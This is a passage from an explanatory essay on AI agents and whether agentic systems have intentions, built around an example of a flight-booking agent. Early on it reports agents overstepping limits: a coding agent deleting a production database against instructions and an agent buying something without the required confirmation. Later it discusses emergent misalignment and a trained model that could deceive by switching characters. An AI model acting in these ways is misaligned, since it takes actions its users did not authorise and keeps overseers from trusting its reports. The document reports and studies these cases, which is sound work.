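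Reported incidents suggest that this is a practical problem. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. A test of the final result might have missed the second failure, since the agent did buy something the user had been looking for.

τ-bench measures part of this through its compliance score. The rules require the agent to verify a customer's identity, for example, and to leave bookings alone unless the customer has asked for a change. The share of tasks without a violation rose from 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across models. Those are mistakes in carrying out the assigned task, so the figures cover more than overstepping.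 They also come from GPT-4o, which judged the runs, and from only 26 tasks.

Even a low violation rate may be too high for a system that runs all day. At 3%, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day breaks a rule about 30 times a day. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so the number of violations is a poor guide to the expected damage.

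Developers now treat staying within authorised scope as a condition for release. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model did this better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within scope in internal tests. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the GPT-6 Astra result only compares it with an earlier model. Still, the case shows that a developer may withhold a new model for going beyond its assigned task, even if it performs that task well.

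An engineer can enforce some limits outside the model, for example by withholding the production database password from the agent. Other limits depend on what the user meant. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the project folder" is permitting some deletions but not others. Both kinds use the same command, so a permission check cannot distinguish them without information about the user's purpose.

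## Whether the whole system has intentions

When an agent deletes files that its user wanted to keep, the user will probably ask what it was trying to do, which assumes that it had an intention. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) gives the philosophers' definition of an intentional action as one done for a reason. If a person wrote the same text as a language model, we would assume that they wanted to cooperate and believed that what they wrote would achieve that. Frankish asks whether the model has any such beliefs and desires.

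Suppose that on Wednesday Maya asks an agentic system to get her to Lisbon by 9 a.m. next Tuesday for under €400. The harness stores this goal in a file. The model proposes a Monday evening flight, and the harness buys the ticket and adds the plan to the file. On Friday the airline cancels the flight. The harness starts a new conversation containing the file and the airline's message. The system then claims a refund and books a Monday morning flight.

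An agent can change its plan and still have had an intention. On Bratman's account, someone who intends to fly on Monday evening doesn't reconsider every hour, but if the flight no longer exists, they drop that plan and still intend to reach Lisbon. The system behaved this way. If it had searched again for the best flight whenever a price changed, it would have had a goal but no settled plan, much like Cicero, which recomputed its intents after every message.

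### How little an attribution can claim

Maya's system easily meets Andreas's low standard, on which even a robot's motion planner has beliefs and goals. The airline's message updates the system's record of the flight, and the stored goal guides what it books. Ordinary software that automatically rebooks passengers would also meet this standard.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more demanding test, the intentional stance. An observer works out what a system should believe and want, assumes that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires, and predicts its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Dennett's view that a system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They add that, for Dennett, the method must also explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact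 does, a condition that excludes thermometers.

The alternatives to the intentional stance work badly for Maya's system. Nobody can inspect the billions of numbers in the network and predict which flight the system will choose. The harness's code shows that it will call the model on Friday, but not what the model will propose. But an observer who assumes that the system wants Maya in Lisbon by nine can predict that it will reject a cheap flight that lands on Tuesday at noon.

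This prediction could be wrong. In the maze experiments, an observer who assumed that the agent's only goal was to reach the exit would not have predicted its detours to a useless key. If Maya's system chose the noon flight in one run out of three, we would have much less reason to say that it wants her to arrive on time.

Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism, which does not require a system to be conscious or intelligent to have beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire", which let researchers discuss such states without first settling whether they are real beliefs and desires.

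### The network and the conversation

Even if the attribution is justified, it isn't obvious which part of the system has the intention. The trained network is a poor candidate. It may be planning someone else's trip while it searches for Maya's flights to Lisbon, and its weights contain nothing about either trip. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports similar objections from Chalmers, who notes that a model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one processor can handle many conversations and a single conversation can move between data centres.

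Beckmann and Butlin consider the "virtual instance" a stronger candidate. This is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation's context from the one before. A thread can continue even if the provider switches models during the conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both. He argues that each step of a conversation is a separate event, which may happen in a different place (Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas), with little except the transcript to connect them. In his view, the lasting character that users seem to be talking to is an illusion.

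Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads also connect successive steps, in addition to the transcript, by carrying internal vectors from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on $8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$ such links, from 8 heads in each of 80 layers to 100 earlier positions. This is good evidence that successive steps are causally connected. But if the model stays the same, it can recompute those vectors from the transcript, apart from small rounding differences. The vectors therefore add causal links between steps, but essentially no information beyond what the text and weights already determine.

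For Maya's trip, the connection between conversations matters more than the connection within one. Friday's conversation is new, so it involves a new virtual instance, and only the file connects it to Wednesday's. The two conversations could belong to the same thread if passing on a file counts as passing on the context. If it doesn't, whatever formed the intention on Wednesday no longer exists when the system changes the plan.

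### Intentions that belong to a character

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, describes a conversational system as playing a role. On this view, any intention belongs to the character it plays, and the network has none of its own. If a chatbot without tools writes "I've booked your flight", the sentence is like a line in a play, because no booking exists and the chatbot has no way to check.

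In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan argues that the gap between role-playing beliefs or intentions and really having them can narrow. It makes more sense to speak literally of a system's beliefs, and to a degree its goals and intentions, once it can consult the outside world. A longer lifetime and a persistent memory might eventually justify speaking of its needs and desires. Maya's system can look up the booking and correct a false statement about it, so it is already doing more than pure role play.

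Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the bolder view that the characters in conversations with language models can have minds. They compare such a conversation with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which one player plays a queen and another plays a bard. Talking about the queen's desires helps to predict the game, but a simpler explanation mentions only the players' minds, so the queen and the bard don't have minds of their own. Keeling and Street argue that a conversation with a language model has no such simpler explanation. The character emerges as the user and the model predict each other, and it can persist even if several models take turns producing it.

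This account fits a chat better than Maya's trip. On Friday the system claims the refund and books a new flight while she is asleep, so there is no exchange with a user from which a character could emerge. A defender would have to argue that Wednesday's character continues through the file, or that the airline's messages can replace the user's.

### How training selects a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. In their account, post-training then draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

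If this is right, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. The best-known support comes from "emergent misalignment". Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the network initially gives a 1% probability to a malicious Assistant and 99% to a well-meaning one. The malicious Assistant puts a security hole in half of its answers, and the well-meaning one in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the probability is about 9% after one example and 91% after three. But if the user asked for insecure code, both Assistants would write it and the odds would not change. Consistent with this, researchers found that models trained on the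 same code did not become broadly misaligned when the user explicitly asked for insecure code in the training prompts.

This evidence is weaker than it could be because, by the same calculation, the persona selection model could have explained a careless but friendly Assistant just as well. Many well-meaning programmers write insecure code through carelessness. If careless programmers do so as often as malicious ones, the examples cannot distinguish between them, and careless programmers are far more common. Another result is harder to explain in more than one way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

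Probes and interventions provide further support. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a network's activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues caution that representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

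### Whether anything acts behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant is enough to predict what the system will do. At one extreme of the range they describe, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for purposes of its own. They call this agent a "shoggoth", after a fictional monster. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant without wanting anything.

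A "router", a simple mechanism that selects characters, is an intermediate possibility. Suppose a travel company trains its agent to maximise sales. The network might learn to present itself as a frank adviser to some customers and a pushy salesman to others, depending on which character sells more to each. The system could then pursue total sales even if neither character cares about them. Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility for deception. A model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might switch to a character who knows of nothing after 2020, so the system could deceive without any character lying.

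The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a programming file. A hidden agent with constant goals would probably have shown more sign of them in this output.

A coin-flip experiment is evidence for the opposite view. In a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user said they would pose a probability problem if a coin came up heads and ask for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. The model then had to continue the user's message with the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the pre-trained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so post-training had affected text outside the Assistant's turns. That could mean that the network has preferences of its own,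 or that the Assistant's traits leak into other text. In either case, if an engineer uses the same model to forecast the results of an action, its preferences might bias the forecast.

More reinforcement learning could make the persona account less accurate. Networks that started from random numbers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse existing characters as long as they offer an easy way to score well. They may no longer offer one if developers train models for tasks unlike anything people do, such as directly running hundreds of factories. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less accurate, though this was an unmeasured impression from researchers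 at one developer.

The answer also affects whether the character has intentions of its own. If the network is an agent playing a part, the Assistant resembles Roberta's queen, and the simpler explanation refers only to the player's intentions. That explanation is unavailable if the network has no intentions.

### Stored goals as real desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model by itself has stable enough desires to be an agent. But they argue that a "language agent", a system that combines a model with stored observations, goals and plans, has real beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. Their main example is the simulated village of *Generative Agents*, where the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in a character's memory.

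In Maya's case, the stored goal would be the desire and the record of the cancellation would be a belief. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The system has such a disposition. On another theory, a desire is an internal representation with the right content and the right effects. An engineer can test the effects by changing "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the file and checking whether the system books a flight to Porto.

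However, the sentence affects behaviour only because the network reads and usually follows it. Other text in the context can override it, as the inserted sentences did in the maze experiments. If an advertisement on an airline's website could make the system send Maya to Madrid, the sentence about Lisbon would be a poor candidate for a desire.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also need to explain why a puppet doesn't have desires, since its behaviour can be as complex as a person's. They answer that every movement of a marionette is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. By this test, Maya's system is not a puppet on Friday, because she wanted to reach Lisbon but had no thoughts about the Monday morning flight. If the harness had prompted her to approve the purchase, her decision would partly explain it, but the system would still have chosen which flight to propose.

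Dung and Thormann (2026) use the term "inflationists" for philosophers who explain the success of language models by their mental states. For brevity, they apply "LLM" both to bare models and to applications built on them. The difference between the two matters here because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case depends on the stored goals and plans. In an earlier paper, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examined the model's internal representations and dispositions to act, and argued that the model meets key conditions of several theories of representation. A harness could strengthen the part of such a case that concerns dispositions to act by supplying the same goal in every conversation.

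### What the sceptics find missing

People can intend things in which they have no stake. A travel agent on the last day before retirement may intend to book a customer's flight to Lisbon without caring whether the customer gets there. Some object that the system loses nothing if Maya misses her meeting, but that doesn't rule out its having intentions.

The sceptic can answer that the travel agent at least cares about other things. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Maya's system has the disposition, but nothing in the example shows attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might just mean that the disposition comes from reasoning towards one's basic goals, not from habit or compulsion. This would let the system qualify, but it leaves out the appeal Heathwood had in mind. However, his distinction concerns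 which desires make a life go well, and an intention to book a flight may need only the disposition.

Birch objects that no self lasts long enough to have the intention. This objection has some force against a virtual instance that ends with Wednesday's conversation, but less against the whole system, whose file and harness persist until Friday. Critics can fairly say that a file and a program are not a self, but Bratman's kind of commitment requires a plan that lasts and guides later choices, and the file provides one.

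Other sceptics doubt that the system's states have the right content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the model's "I have booked the morning flight" has no literal meaning, though Maya's "Be in Lisbon by 9 a.m." does. The argument cannot by itself show that the system lacks intentions, because that is one of its premises. Someone who accepts that selection and learning can give internal states their content will probably reject that premise.

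### What the choice changes for an engineer

The views agree more than one might expect about where to store Maya's goal. Training can give the network general habits, such as asking before it spends money, but developers won't retrain it for one trip. A prompt that describes a careful travel agent shapes the character only while the harness keeps supplying it, so the deadline has to be in the file. *Role Architectures*, a 2023 essay on safe uses of language models, recommends keeping any persistent memory readable so people can audit it. It also points out that writing a long-term plan can be a short task. Maya's system can therefore follow a plan for a week even if no run of the model lasts more than a few minutes.

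The views imply different fixes when something goes wrong. If the system books the noon flight because the file leaves out the deadline, the engineer should correct the way the harness writes notes. If the deadline was there and the model ignored it, a program that compares arrival times would help. If the system tells every customer that no cheaper flights exist, when the company has only told it not to offer them, the fault may lie in training. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding a false denial makes the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, so the company should train the model to answer that it can't discuss those fares. If a router chooses the characters, making the Assistant more honest may not be enough, and the company would also have to change what it rewards. The engineer can narrow down the cause by changing the file, prompt or model one at a time and repeating the run.

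Suppose the company replaces the model on Thursday. On Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance view, a different mind books the second flight, though that would be true of any new conversation. They also take seriously a "model-persona" view, in which the individual is a character as produced by one particular model, so the upgrade replaces that individual. On Keeling and Street's view, the same character could continue. If the agent is the whole system, it has received a new part. On any of these views, the engineer can keep the file but has to repeat the reliability tests, because the new model might, for example, count the hotel towards the €400. Deleting the file would do more damage to Maya's trip than replacing the model, since nothing left in the system would refer to Lisbon.

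The system books the same flight and makes mistakes just as often whether the intention belongs to the network, the character, the whole system or nothing at all. The airline still charges Maya's card on Friday, so the spending limit should stay outside the model.
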